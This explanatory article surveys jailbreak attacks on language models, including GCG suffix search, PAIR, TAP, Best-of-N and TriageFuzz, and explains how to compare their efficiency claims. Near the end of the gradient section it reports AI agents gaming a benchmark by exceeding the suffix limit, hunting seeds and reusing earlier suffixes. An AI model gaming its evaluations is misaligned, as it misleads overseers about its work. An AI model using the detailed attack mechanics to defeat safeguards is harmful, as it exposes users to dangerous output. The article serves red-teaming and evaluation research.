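# Query-efficient jailbreak attacks on large language models: how they work and how to compare them fairly

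## What a query-efficient jailbreak attack is

A jailbreak attack is a search for an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. A query-efficient attack is one whose designers claim it finds such an input in few attempts, often with only small changes to the wording of the request. Developers and outside testers run these attacks to learn how well a model's safeguards hold. Published results are hard to compare because "efficient" has at least three meanings and experiments differ in what the attacker can see, which resources they count and how they decide that an attack worked.

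### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, though models differ in how they cut up the same text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

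p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned most of what it knows. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text, including harmful material. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the usual stages after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people consider ideal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Refusal training is the part of this process in which the model learns to decline dangerous requests from examples and preferences that favour declining them.

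NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt, sent by the system's own user, that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Jailbreaks are possible because refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but does not reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training, so an unusual prompt can still elicit them. Some prompts, such as requests in a cipher or a rare language, work because the model can understand them even though they look unlike anything in its safety training. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

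Developers now use more than refusals to protect their models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of protection around the GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers that screen for abuse, and offline detection. The target model in an attack is therefore the language model together with any filters around it. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a success rate measured on one model can be out of date after the next release. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also trained models to give whatever part of an answer is safe, so a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing harmful.

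### Why testers automate the search

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, including the role-play prompts that spread online as "Do Anything Now". Writing them takes skill and time, so testers can't cover as many cases this way as they would like. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. Developers also have to repeat their tests whenever they change a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, followed by new rounds of automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weak points.

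The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' safeguards from outside so that the companies can fix them. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system that human attackers had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours. Failing to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence about a safeguard than finding one. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what somebody with more time, more resources or better luck could find.

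### Who can see what

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights (the numbers set by training) and can compute gradients, which show how changing the input would change the probability of a given output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama has this access. An attacker with grey-box access can see some token probabilities but not the weights or gradients, as when a company's API returns probabilities along with the text. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text the model returns, like someone using a public chatbot.

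Papers do not apply these labels consistently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classes an attack called LAA as grey-box because it reads token probabilities, while *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as black-box. Both papers put AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate new prompts from human-written ones, outside the black-box group, but *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of black-box attacks. Readers who see "black-box" in an abstract should still check whether the attack used token probabilities at any point.

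### Two lines of work from 2023

By 2023, researchers had known for about a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. The same idea had worked badly on chatbots, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. Automatic searches through such swaps had mostly failed against safety-trained models.

Zou, Wang and colleagues got such a search to work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023). Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker appends to a request. The search favours suffixes that make the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to help, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to provide what was requested.

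GCG needs white-box access, but its suffixes also worked on models whose weights the attackers did not have, which is called transfer. The attacker prepares an attack on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and then tries the finished text on the target. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco as surrogates. One resulting suffix succeeded on GPT-3.5 for 47.4% of 388 harmful requests. When they tried up to four prompts per request and counted any success, the rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggest that Vicuna was a good surrogate for OpenAI's models because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Longer searches could make transfer worse, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the surrogates.

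The second line began that October, when Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, an attacker model (a second language model) writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. The method needs only black-box access. According to the abstract, PAIR often takes fewer than twenty queries, which the paper compares with roughly 256,000 for GCG.

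The two numbers count different things. A query in the strict sense is a target call, one response that the target model generates. GCG's 256,000 are evaluations of candidate suffixes (500 rounds of 512 each) on a copy of the model that the attacker runs, and scoring a candidate does not require a full response. The size of PAIR's advantage therefore depends heavily on the unit. On Vicuna, where PAIR averaged 10 queries per success, the paper's figures show PAIR using about 25,000 times fewer queries than GCG and running about 190 times faster, in 34 seconds instead of 1.8 hours.

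Chao and colleagues also retested transfer and found that GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 for 57% of requests but on a newer version of GPT-4 for only 4%. They used different test requests and scoring from Zou and colleagues, so the fall from their 46.9% doesn't reliably measure progress. The results do show that successful transfer to one model guarantees little about transfer to another.

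Many attacks have followed, most with efficiency figures from their developers' own set-ups. In 2026, He and colleagues compared eleven attacks, giving each the same number of target calls. The ranking changed depending on that number, and some simple methods with no attacker model performed about as well as far more elaborate ones.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

In the first sense, a query-efficient attack makes few calls to the target model. This matters most to attackers outside the laboratory, because companies limit how often customers may call a model, monitor for abuse and suspend accounts. AISI ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

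Papers also use the word to mean few iterations. An iteration is one round of the attack's search loop, and what a round involves varies widely between attacks. A round of GCG can score 512 candidates without calling the target, while a round of PAIR makes one call to the target in each of the conversations it runs. Chu and colleagues found that "step" meant an optimisation round in the GCG paper and a call to the target in the paper on TAP, another attack that uses an attacker model. In their own comparison, they allowed most of the iterative attacks 50 changes to the prompt and GCG 500 rounds, limits they chose so that the methods would perform comparably.

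Finally, an attack can make only small changes to the text. GCG leaves the request unchanged and, in the original experiments, added 20 tokens, or about fifteen English words. PAIR may rewrite the entire prompt. A perturbation limit restricts how much the attacker may change, or in what way. It applies to the form of the attack, not to how much work it takes to find one.

The transferred suffix shows that an attack can be efficient in one of these senses and inefficient in another. At the settings Zou and colleagues report, one search on two surrogate models examines 256,000 candidate suffixes and scores each on up to 25 requests per model, for as many as 12.8 million evaluations. The attacker then needs at most four target calls per request to reach a success rate of 86.6% on GPT-3.5. That is one of the lowest target-call counts on record, but the search takes many iterations and a great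 deal of computation, which the attacker can spread over many requests by reusing the suffix. By contrast, AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries but cost about $330, a trivial sum for a laboratory.

### Reading a claim of "90% success in 10 queries"

Chao and colleagues' result for their PAIR attack on Vicuna comes close to this claim. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 behaviours (a behaviour is one harmful request in a test set), with an average of 10.0 queries per success. But that average leaves out the failures, and the attack could use up to 90 queries on each behaviour. Counting each failure as 90 queries raises the average to about 20 per behaviour. On an early Claude model, PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success but succeeded on only 3 of 100 behaviours.

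Anyone who wants to assess such a claim needs to know five things.

1. What access did the attacker have, and to what system? The model's version, its filters and its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's text) all belong in the answer. Park and colleagues held LAA's prompts fixed against one Llama 2 model and changed only the system prompt, to one that had nothing to do with safety. Success went from 2% to 58%.

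2. What could the attacker change? Some attacks may only append a suffix and others may rewrite everything. One attack in Chu and colleagues' study leaves the request untouched and varies the settings by which the model picks its tokens, with 50 tries per question.

3. What does the 10 count? It could be target calls, iterations or an average over successes, and it may or may not be a cap. The clearest form is ASR@10, the attack success rate (the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeds) when each behaviour gets at most ten target calls. Even that omits work done elsewhere. He and colleagues found no attack built on an attacker model that was economical in both target calls and calls to the attacker model. Some researchers convert everything into FLOPs, a count of computation that does not depend on the hardware.

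4. Who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded? Chao and colleagues checked several automatic judges against human labels on 100 examples. A rule-based judge from the GCG work passed 23% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, passed only 7%, but it missed 47% of the real ones.

5. What is the 90% better than? The comparison should include cheap attacks with the same ten calls, and also no attack at all. Chu and colleagues put their forbidden questions to Llama 3 directly and recorded success on 39% of them. Park and colleagues also included the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in their tests, with different requests and a different judging procedure, and got 0% without an attack. The same 90% would mean a much larger gain in the second experiment than in the first.

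## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can learn more from a refusal than that the prompt failed. They can compute how likely the model was to begin its reply by agreeing, which indicates how close the prompt came to working. GCG searches for prompts that raise this probability, and most later white-box attacks are variations of GCG.

### The token-forcing loss

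The attacker first chooses an opening for the reply, t₁…tₘ, usually a phrase that agrees to help and then restates the request. For a request x and a suffix s, the token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(s) = −log p(t₁…tₘ | x, s)

A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the opening. The opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the opening has a probability of about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. At 0.9 per token, the opening's probability is about 0.35 and the loss is 1.05.

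Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, which is meant to keep the reply on topic. They also considered forcing only the first word, but a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes an agreeable first word more likely. Forcing a complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording when many would do, and the resulting suffix would fit only one request.

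### One iteration of GCG

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, so the attacker improves one suffix step by step. Even replacing just one token can be done in 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways. GCG narrows these down as follows.

1. The attacker runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient. Inside the model each token is a vector, its embedding. If g is the gradient at some position, a is the embedding of the token now there and b is the embedding of a possible replacement, the swap should change the loss by about g · (b − a). One backward pass is enough to estimate all 640,000 swaps.

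2. At each position, the attacker shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss. That leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.

3. The attacker draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist. Each one gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current suffix in one token.

4. The attacker runs the model forwards on every candidate, computes its true loss and keeps the candidate with the lowest.

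The last step is necessary because the gradient only approximates the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. This step also accounts for nearly all the computation, since it takes 512 forward passes, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Each iteration tests a tenth of the shortlist and less than a thousandth of all single swaps. In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise for several iterations.

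Choosing the position at random matters a great deal. An older method, AutoPrompt, follows almost the same steps but picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 with the same number of candidates per iteration. GCG got the model to output an exact string of their choosing in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. The gap was smaller on the easier task of getting the model to attempt a harmful request in any words, where GCG succeeded in 56% of cases and AutoPrompt in 45%.

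To find one suffix that works on many requests, the attacker sums the gradients and losses across the requests. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix they built this way from 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

### Making the search faster

The gradient from a single iteration is noisy, especially if the suffix has to work on many requests whose gradients differ. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) instead uses a running average of gradients, called momentum. Its method, MAC, updates the average by the rule g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ, where gₜ is the newest gradient and μ sets how much of the old average to keep. In short searches for shared suffixes on Vicuna, momentum raised average success from 38.1% to 48.6%. Each figure averages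 five runs with a standard deviation of 9 to 15 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For suffixes that only had to work on one request, momentum barely changed the average number of steps, from 12.62 to 12.55.

GCG can also rank a distant token above a nearer one that lies in a better direction, because its estimate g · (b − a) grows with the length of the step as well as with how directly the step points downhill. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first shortlists tokens by direction alone, then favours longer steps. With the rest of the attack unchanged, this raised success on Llama 2 from 55% to 65% and cut the average search from 702 iterations to 620.

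A small model can also do much of the scoring. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced probe sampling, in which a small draft model such as GPT-2 scores all 512 candidates while the target scores a small random sample of them. The attacker measures how closely the two models' rankings of that sample agree, as a number α between 0 and 1. The target then scores only the draft model's best (1 − α) × 512 / R candidates, where R is a constant, so closer agreement leaves fewer candidates for the target to score. With R = 8 and α = 0.5, it scores 32.

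On Llama 2 this cut the time per iteration from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, but the search still ran for 500 iterations, so a table that counts only iterations would not show the 3.5-fold speedup. Success also rose from 69% to 81%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the extra randomness. With Flan-T5 instead of GPT-2 as the draft model, success fell to 57%. A simpler change, adding simulated annealing (a standard technique that sometimes accepts a worse candidate) to ordinary GCG, made iterations 3.4 times faster and left success at 68%.

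Other methods change several tokens per iteration. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, take the seven best single-token swaps and merge them one at a time, producing suffixes with one change, two changes, and so on. They score these suffixes and keep the best. On the one question they used to choose the number seven, the search converged in about 400 iterations instead of 2,000. Across their test set, the average fell much less, from 510 iterations to 418, though success on Llama 2 rose from 54% to 72%. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) also changes several tokens at once, and uses the gradient to choose their positions.

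Jia and colleagues saved far more by starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which alone cut the average to 64 iterations. Their full method, I-GCG, combines this warm start with merged swaps and a different target opening, and reached 100% success on Llama 2 in an average of 55 iterations. That average excludes the iterations needed to find the first suffix. Xu and colleagues, who also use a warm start, run 1,000 iterations to find theirs. Spread over a test set of 50 behaviours, this adds 20 iterations per behaviour, but somebody attacking a single behaviour has to run all 1,000. When Xu and colleagues tested I-GCG from a fixed starting suffix instead, it succeeded on 68% of behaviours and took 604 iterations on average.

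GCG has to guess and check only because tokens are discrete. Continuous relaxation avoids this by letting each position hold a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary, so the attacker can adjust the weights by ordinary gradient descent. However, the final prompt has to consist of real tokens, and converting the blends into tokens often destroys the effect. Two early relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, never produced an exact target string in Zou and colleagues' tests. ADC, the method in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), concentrates the weights gradually until each position holds a single token. It had the highest success rate on seven of eight models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

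All these methods still follow a single suffix for hundreds of iterations. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the same 500 iterations among several shorter searches. Its method, BOSS, runs ten separate searches of 30 iterations each, then continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 iterations each. The goal was a single suffix that works for all behaviours, and the paper used 20 behaviours to find it and 200 to test it. On Llama 2, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195.

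The time saving is puzzling, since both searches make 500 updates. The prompts in this experiment also told the model how to begin its reply, so the attack did not rely on the suffix alone. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains with suffixes built on another model, Yi-1.5, but those results deserve less weight because the standard deviations in their table are placeholders, according to a note on it.

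Breadth also explains less of the gain than the paper's title suggests. BOSS chooses among suffixes with a score that combines the average loss, the loss on the hardest half of the behaviours and the share of behaviours whose loss is below a threshold. When Xiao and colleagues kept the ten runs but made the final choice by average loss alone, the success rate was 55.0%. Making that choice with the full score raised it to 78.7%, so the search had already found a much better suffix than the one with the lowest average loss.

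### Low loss without a harmful answer

The token-forcing loss covers only the opening of the reply, so a model can produce that opening word for word and then refuse, or continue with something harmless that resembles an answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of code that names a dangerous function but implements it safely.

Sometimes the model complies with a different request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested a GCG suffix built on 25 harmful requests. Two Qwen2.5 models stopped refusing, but they wrote about subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the replies averaged 0.049 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.026 for the 32-billion one. The same attack averaged 0.286 on Llama 3.1. *SlotGCG* (2026) notes that a judge looking only for refusal phrases can count agreeable but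 irrelevant replies as successes. Zhang and Wei used such a judge, as did Zhao and colleagues, so the gains they report are only in avoiding refusals.

Conversely, the loss can stay high even though the attack already works, because the model may be ready to comply in words other than the chosen opening. Xiao and colleagues point out that in a search for a shared suffix, such behaviours continue to take effort away from the harder ones.

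Jia and colleagues responded by changing the opening so that the model both agrees to help and describes its own output as harmful, which is supposed to commit it more firmly to a harmful answer. On Llama 2, this change alone raised the success rate from 54% to 82%, but it also lengthened the average search from 510 iterations to 955 because the new opening is harder to force. Xu and colleagues argue that a model trained to be safe will resist calling its own output harmful, and that the search wastes effort overcoming this resistance.

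TAO-Attack goes back to a plain opening, t, and adds penalties for what comes after it. Before the search, the attacker collects some of the model's refusals to the request. In the first stage the loss includes one of these refusals, r:

L₁(s) = −log p(t | x, s) + α log p(r | x, s, t)

The first term rewards the opening, as before. The second raises the loss when the model is likely to follow the opening with the refusal, and α sets the size of the penalty. Once the model does produce the opening, the attacker switches to a second loss:

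L₂(s) = −log p(t | x, s) + β log p(c | x, s, t)

Here c is the text the model wrote after the opening in the current iteration, and β weights the penalty. If c is a harmless imitation of an answer, the penalty moves the search away from it. The attacker doesn't need an example of a harmful answer because the penalty uses only the model's latest unsatisfactory one. If the model starts refusing again for several iterations in a row, the search goes back to the first loss.

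From the same starting suffix, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of behaviours on Llama 2 in an average of 305 iterations, compared with 68% in 604 for I-GCG. Each TAO-Attack iteration took slightly longer, at 6.1 or 7.1 seconds depending on the stage, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG. Even at the slower rate, an average TAO-Attack run would take about 36 minutes, compared with 57 for I-GCG. TAO-Attack also needs the model to write out a reply in every iteration, to check what follows the opening, whereas GCG's search runs the model only to score candidates.

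Most of the improvement seems to come from the first loss. In a separate test on Llama 2, the direction-first choice of tokens with Jia and colleagues' opening reached a 65% success rate in 620 iterations. Replacing that opening with a plain one and adding the refusal penalty raised the rate to 100% in 261 iterations. Adding the second loss saved only 18 more iterations. Xu and colleagues changed the opening and added the penalty together, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

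TAO-Attack's better objective did not make suffixes transfer much more widely. Xu and colleagues used it to build a shared suffix on Vicuna. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG, but on only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and 4% to Gemini 2.

### A controlled comparison

Improvements over GCG often shrink when other researchers test them. Probe sampling raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by 12 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests but by 2 points in Jia and colleagues' tests. I-GCG reached 100% on Llama 2 in its developers' tests, but when Xiao and colleagues used it to build one suffix for all behaviours, it reached 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for plain GCG.

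*Claudini* (2026) runs 33 published methods, dating from 2019 to 2026, through the same tests with the same number of FLOPs and the same suffix length. It removes parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as penalties on refusals, and gives the methods the ordinary token-forcing loss. This largely removes differences in objective, so the comparison is about how well each method searches.

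In the main test, the target is a string of ten random tokens. A random string has no meaning for a method to exploit, so only a good search can make the model produce it. The team scored each method by its average loss on strings not used during development, across five open models. They also automatically tuned 25 of the published methods on one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 trials each. The table shows the average loss across all five models for plain GCG and four of the search rules described above.

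| Search rule | Loss before tuning | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG (merged swaps only) | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| TAO-Attack (direction first) | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC (continuous relaxation) | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Before tuning, the best of the 33 methods had a loss of 3.23. Tuning alone brought plain GCG to 3.26, so a new method that beats GCG run at default settings may do so only because its own settings are better. Tuning ADC on Qwen improved its results on that model but worsened them on the other four.

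The team then had AI agents try to write better search algorithms. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, could read the code and results of the published methods. It wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed budget, looked at the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. Its best methods had an average loss of 1.85 on the held-out strings, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. On Llama 2, however, the two best agent-written methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than untuned GCG's 4.15.

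A second test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads a message and classifies it as safe or unsafe under a given policy. An attack succeeds if its suffix makes the model classify a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of these, while the best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

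A gap of 13 requests out of 40 is too large to attribute to chance, but the comparison favours the agent in two ways. The 25 tuned baselines belong to the random-string test, so this test compares methods the agent had refined over many rounds with published methods that lacked that tuning. The team also reports the version from each run that did best on the 40 test requests, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The forced output is the verdict the attacker wants, so low loss is nearly the same as success. An attack on a chatbot would still have to get a harmful answer out of the model behind the filter.

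The team did include tuned baselines in a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has been asked to process. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The team took the agent's methods from the random-string test without developing them further. The best of these methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. Compared with the safeguard result, this is better evidence that the agent found stronger general search methods.

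Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it started with the full library of earlier methods. On the random strings used in development, it reduced the loss to 0.12 with the library, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG and an internet connection.

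The agents also found ways to cheat. Late in one run on the safeguard model, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each attempt from the previous attempt's best suffix. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the methods did no better on held-out requests. Reusing an earlier suffix is close to the warm start that Jia and colleagues present as an improvement. *Claudini* classes it as gaming the test because the computation used to find the earlier suffix is not counted in the budget.

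## Attacks that see only the model's replies

An attacker without gradients or token probabilities has no loss to reduce. When two prompts both fail, only the wording of the replies can show which came closer. Most black-box attacks therefore repeat the same loop:

1. Propose a prompt for the behaviour.
2. Send it to the target, at the cost of one target call.
3. Score the reply with a judge and stop if it counts as a success.
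4. Use the score, and sometimes the reply itself, to decide what to try next.

The attacks differ mainly in how they propose prompts and in how much they learn from a failure.

### Revision by an attacker model

In PAIR, the attacker model receives the harmful request, a description of its task and some example outputs. In each round, it writes a prompt and a short assessment of how that prompt improves on the previous one. If the prompt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the target's reply and the score, and its context includes all earlier rounds. The target receives each prompt without any record of earlier attempts.

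Chao and colleagues run 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so PAIR makes at most 90 calls to the target. They favour many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, success fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. Although PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, much of its success seems to come from trying many different openings, since each conversation has so few rounds.

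*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator, which is another language model, discards versions that no longer request the same thing as the original. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as success. If nothing succeeds, the ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round, each with its own conversation history. Ten rounds use at most 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 target calls. PAIR is the special case with one new version per prompt and no discarding.

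On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 behaviours with an average of 16.2 target calls, compared with 78% and 40.3 calls for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of behaviours and PAIR on 24%, but TAP made about twice as many calls, averaging 116.2 compared with 55.0. PAIR was probably limited to 60 calls per behaviour, because it averaged exactly 60.0 against Llama 2, where it failed on every behaviour. TAP could make up to 400, so some of its extra success on hard targets may come from the extra attempts.

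### Random variation and selection

Best-of-N makes random changes to the letters and capitalisation of a request, sends the result, and repeats until a reply counts as harmful or the attempts run out. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method still succeeded on 78% of 159 behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 10,000 attempts each, and on 41% with up to 100. Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6%.

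Part of this comes from the target's own randomness, since a model that samples its tokens can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. But the changes to the text matter more. On GPT-4o, trying 500 altered versions of a request succeeded on 56% of behaviours, 22 times the rate for sending the same request 500 times. The success rate keeps rising with the number of attempts, although *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the rise.

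A prompt that Best-of-N finds may not work a second time. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got harmful replies 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also found no relationship between the successful changes to a prompt and the subject of the request. Best-of-N seems to succeed more by chance than by exploiting a stable weakness.

The number of attempts means little unless the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies random changes to the prompt and randomness in the target or its defences as the only two sources of difference. Sending a fixed prompt 100 times to a target with its randomness switched off is equivalent to sending it once.

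Genetic search keeps a population of prompts, scores them, and produces the next generation by randomly altering the best ones or splicing two together. Fuzzing is a similar method, named after the software-testing practice of feeding a program many altered inputs to find the ones that break it. The fuzzing attack GPTFuzz starts from existing jailbreak prompts, so it depends on how well those still work. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTFuzz with 25 target calls per behaviour. The attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours on Qwen2.5-7B but on only 3% on Llama 3 8B.

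With grey-box access, the attacker can guide random search better by using the probabilities that the API returns. The attack called LAA changes some tokens at random, checks how likely the target now is to begin its reply as desired, and keeps the change if that probability has risen. The probability can rise even while the target is refusing, so a failed attempt can still show whether the search is making progress. The method stops working if the API stops returning probabilities.

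### Choosing better prompts before calling the target

One way to reduce target calls is to do more work before each one, as TAP does by filtering out off-topic prompts. On GPT-4 Turbo, the full attack succeeded on 84% of behaviours with an average of 22.5 target calls. Without the filter, it averaged 55.4 calls and succeeded on only 72%. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that success fell because off-topic prompts took some of the ten places in the next round from better ones. Branching also helped, since a version of TAP without it succeeded on only 48% of behaviours, even with up to 40 runs on each.

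The filter adds calls to models other than the target. Each new prompt needs one call to the attacker model and one to the evaluator before it reaches the target, and each reply needs another evaluator call. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP cost less than $3 per behaviour on the commercial models.

TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues, moves the work to an open surrogate model that the attacker runs locally. It assumes that a few words in a request trigger most of the refusal and that different models react to the same words.

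1. Before the attack, they look for the attention head (a component that controls which earlier tokens a model draws on) whose removal most disturbs the way the surrogate represents requests it would refuse.

2. During the attack, that head gives every token in the prompt a weight. An attacker model groups the tokens with high weights into one to three phrases and rewrites those phrases, changing the rest only as far as grammar and sense require.

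3. The target answers every rewritten prompt, and the search stops if one succeeds.

4. Otherwise, a small classifier reads the surrogate's internal state and gives each prompt a refusal score, s. The prompt's share of the next round's rewrites is proportional to exp(−s/τ), so prompts that look less likely to be refused get more of them. The constant τ sets how strong this preference is.

TriageFuzz sends every prompt it generates to the target and saves calls by proposing better prompts, whereas TAP holds some prompts back. In the published algorithm, the target's replies only determine when to stop, and the surrogate provides all other guidance.

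With 25 target calls, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% of behaviours on GPT-4o, compared with 61.5% for PAIR, its best rival on that model. On Llama 3 8B it reached 88%, compared with 48.5% for TAP. But the attacker also has to run a second model on their own hardware, and a count of target calls omits that computation.

Chen and colleagues support their assumption by showing that different models rank prompts by refusal tendency in nearly the same order, with correlations often near 0.9. However, their test mixed harmful and harmless requests, and any two models that can tell these apart will largely agree, even if they disagree about which harmful request is closest to acceptable. The attack results are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues chose the places to edit at random, success rose more slowly on all three targets they tried. Replacing the surrogate with a different model typically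 changed success by only two to four points.

### Getting more information from each reply

PAIR's judge labels each reply a success or a failure, and TAP's gives it a single score. Neither a failure label nor a low score shows whether the target refused, answered a harmless question instead, or agreed but gave nothing useful, and the attacker needs a different next step for each.

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attack called JSB around a more detailed judge. The judge, Jev, is a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. One call to it sorts the reply into seven categories, such as refusing, deflecting and complying, and rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. JSB combines two of these results into a score for the reply y to a request x:

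m(x, y) = P(engage) × S

P(engage) is the probability that the reply at least partly complies, and S is the reply's specificity, from 0 to 1. A reply that almost certainly complies (0.95) but is vague (0.2) scores only 0.19, so compliance alone doesn't count as success in the search.

JSB runs six conversations in parallel, each with its own attacker-model history and current strategy. If a reply engages with the request and beats the conversation's previous best score, the attacker model next tries to improve the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. If not, JSB switches that conversation to an untried strategy. Once a conversation has gone through every strategy without progress, JSB restarts it from the best point any of the six has reached.

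With ten target calls per behaviour, JSB averaged 89.8% success and TAP 79.8% across ten settings (five open models, each tested on two sets of requests). On small commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, JSB averaged 54.3% and TAP 48.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the hardest of the three, with JSB succeeding on 19% of behaviours with ten calls and 31% with forty.

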